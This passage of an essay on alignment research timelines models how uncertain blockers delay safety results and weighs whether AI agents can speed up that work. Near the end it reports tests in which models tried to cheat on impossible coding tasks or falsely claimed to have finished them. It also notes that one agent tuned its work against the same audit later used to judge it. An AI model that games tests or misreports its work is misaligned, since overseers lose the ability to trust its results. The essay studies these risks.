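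Real blockers are probably less predictable than this distribution assumes. With a σ of 1 instead of 0.7, the four blockers would take almost 24 months on average.

### What a team can do about the delay

Trying two approaches to each blocker at once, and moving on as soon as either succeeds, cuts the project's average length from 18.4 months to 11.4 if the two approaches' times are independent. The chance of finishing within a year rises from 17% to about 62%. The total work rises from 18 team-months to about 23, because some of the second team's work is wasted.

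The gain shrinks if the two approaches share weaknesses. If half the variance in their times is shared, the average rises to 13.4 months and the work to 27 team-months, so a lab should prefer a second approach that relies on different assumptions from the first. Correlation can also be useful, because a result from one project may show the team whether to continue with the other. Francetich (2015), in *Managing Multiple Research Projects*, models this choice for two projects of which only one can succeed, and notes that running both costs more but can produce more data.

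A team could also plan to produce something useful before the project ends. If the errors in its estimates are independent, it has almost an 80% chance of clearing the first two blockers within a year, and slightly less than an even chance of clearing the first three. This helps if the early results are useful by themselves, as with a test that catches one common kind of deception but misses others. But a safety argument with two of its four steps missing may not justify anything. Putting the work that gives early results first can also conflict with Steinhardt's rule, if work on the doubtful blocker produces nothing useful until the end.

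A company that plans to deploy a model when the project finishes has to decide what to do if the project runs late. If it deploys after 12 months regardless, there is an 83% chance that the safety result will not be ready. If it waits, deployment slips by almost seven months on average, with a one in ten chance of slipping by more than 16 months. Those delays are expensive, and a competitor might deploy a less safe model in the meantime. But an unsafe deployment could do irreversible damage that is much worse than the losses from a delay.

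Companies sometimes delay other work to meet safety requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes restarting a large training run on 28 August 2026 after a pause connected with new safety and security requirements. The company was still holding back some smaller runs. This shows that a lab will accept some delay, but not that it would wait for an open-ended research problem to be solved.

A company that intends to wait should decide beforehand what evidence would be enough to deploy. Otherwise a team already six months late will be under pressure to accept a partial fix. The company can still publish a date, but with the figures above it would need to allow 28 to 35 months for a 90% chance of meeting it.

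### Whether AI will shorten the hard part

AI may also speed up alignment work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers to pursue promising directions holds alignment back. Their AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. In the work on ten alignment failures, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while each human researcher received $150. At those prices, a lab could afford many more parallel attempts with agents.

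In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith expects AI agents to also help with work that is harder to check, by running the experiments researchers need to improve how they evaluate AI research. If that succeeds, work that is hard to check today might no longer be hard to check by the time a team reaches it.

Chen and colleagues also tried something close to OpenAI's 2023 plan. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding data to train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The true gap may be wider, because the early version had already received some alignment-related training and Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to guide its work.

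In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that such results will extend to the problems that matter most. Their argument does not assume that the AI agents are trying to deceive anyone. They argue that some alignment questions have no clear test and that people's judgment about the answers is systematically flawed. One example is whether a model that behaves well in experiments will also behave well once it is powerful. Agents trained to win human approval will make mistakes on these questions, and the mistakes left after review will be the ones people are worst at noticing.

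Combining many results does not necessarily make a conclusion more reliable, because they may all depend on the same assumption. If ten papers each suggest that a model is safe, but all rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, an eleventh paper that relies on it does not reduce that risk. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to share more of its errors than human research does, because copies of one model share the same training. In most sciences later experiments would expose such a mistake, but in alignment people might discover it only after a company had deployed a dangerous system.

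This objection applies to the time record as well as to safety. If an agent produces a convincing but wrong solution, the team will log the blocker as cleared, perhaps well ahead of schedule. The risk is greatest for blockers that have no solution. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of cases. Newer models may do better, but a false report will be harder to catch for a researcher who, unlike the testers, does not know whether the problem is solvable.

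Even honest agents may speed up alignment research less than other AI research. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took about half an hour. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked alone for days, and studying those will take many long runs, whereas capability research usually gets quicker feedback.

In the four-blocker example, if AI lets researchers clear three of the blockers ten times faster but doesn't speed up the fourth, the project takes 6 months on average instead of 18.4, and the fourth blocker accounts for more than three-quarters of the remaining time. The chance of finishing within a year rises from 17% to about 94%. But the AI would probably speed up capability research too. If it brings the deployment date forward from 12 months to 6, the chance of finishing in time falls to about 64%.

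On these figures, AI labour is well worth using even if it never helps with the hardest blocker. But a blocker counts as cleared in these figures only when the solution works. If the team has a 30% chance of accepting a wrong answer to the fourth blocker, the 64% falls to about 45%. Until there is better evidence, a cautious planner would assume large savings on problems with a reliable test and little or none on the others.

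Researchers could gather that evidence from finished projects. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents the notes and code from research that finished after the models' training cutoff, then measuring how well the agents continue it. The results would already be known, even for questions that were hard to judge at the time. If the agents and some human researchers also predicted how long each project would take, the experiment would produce the paired forecasts and outcomes that are missing for research blockers.
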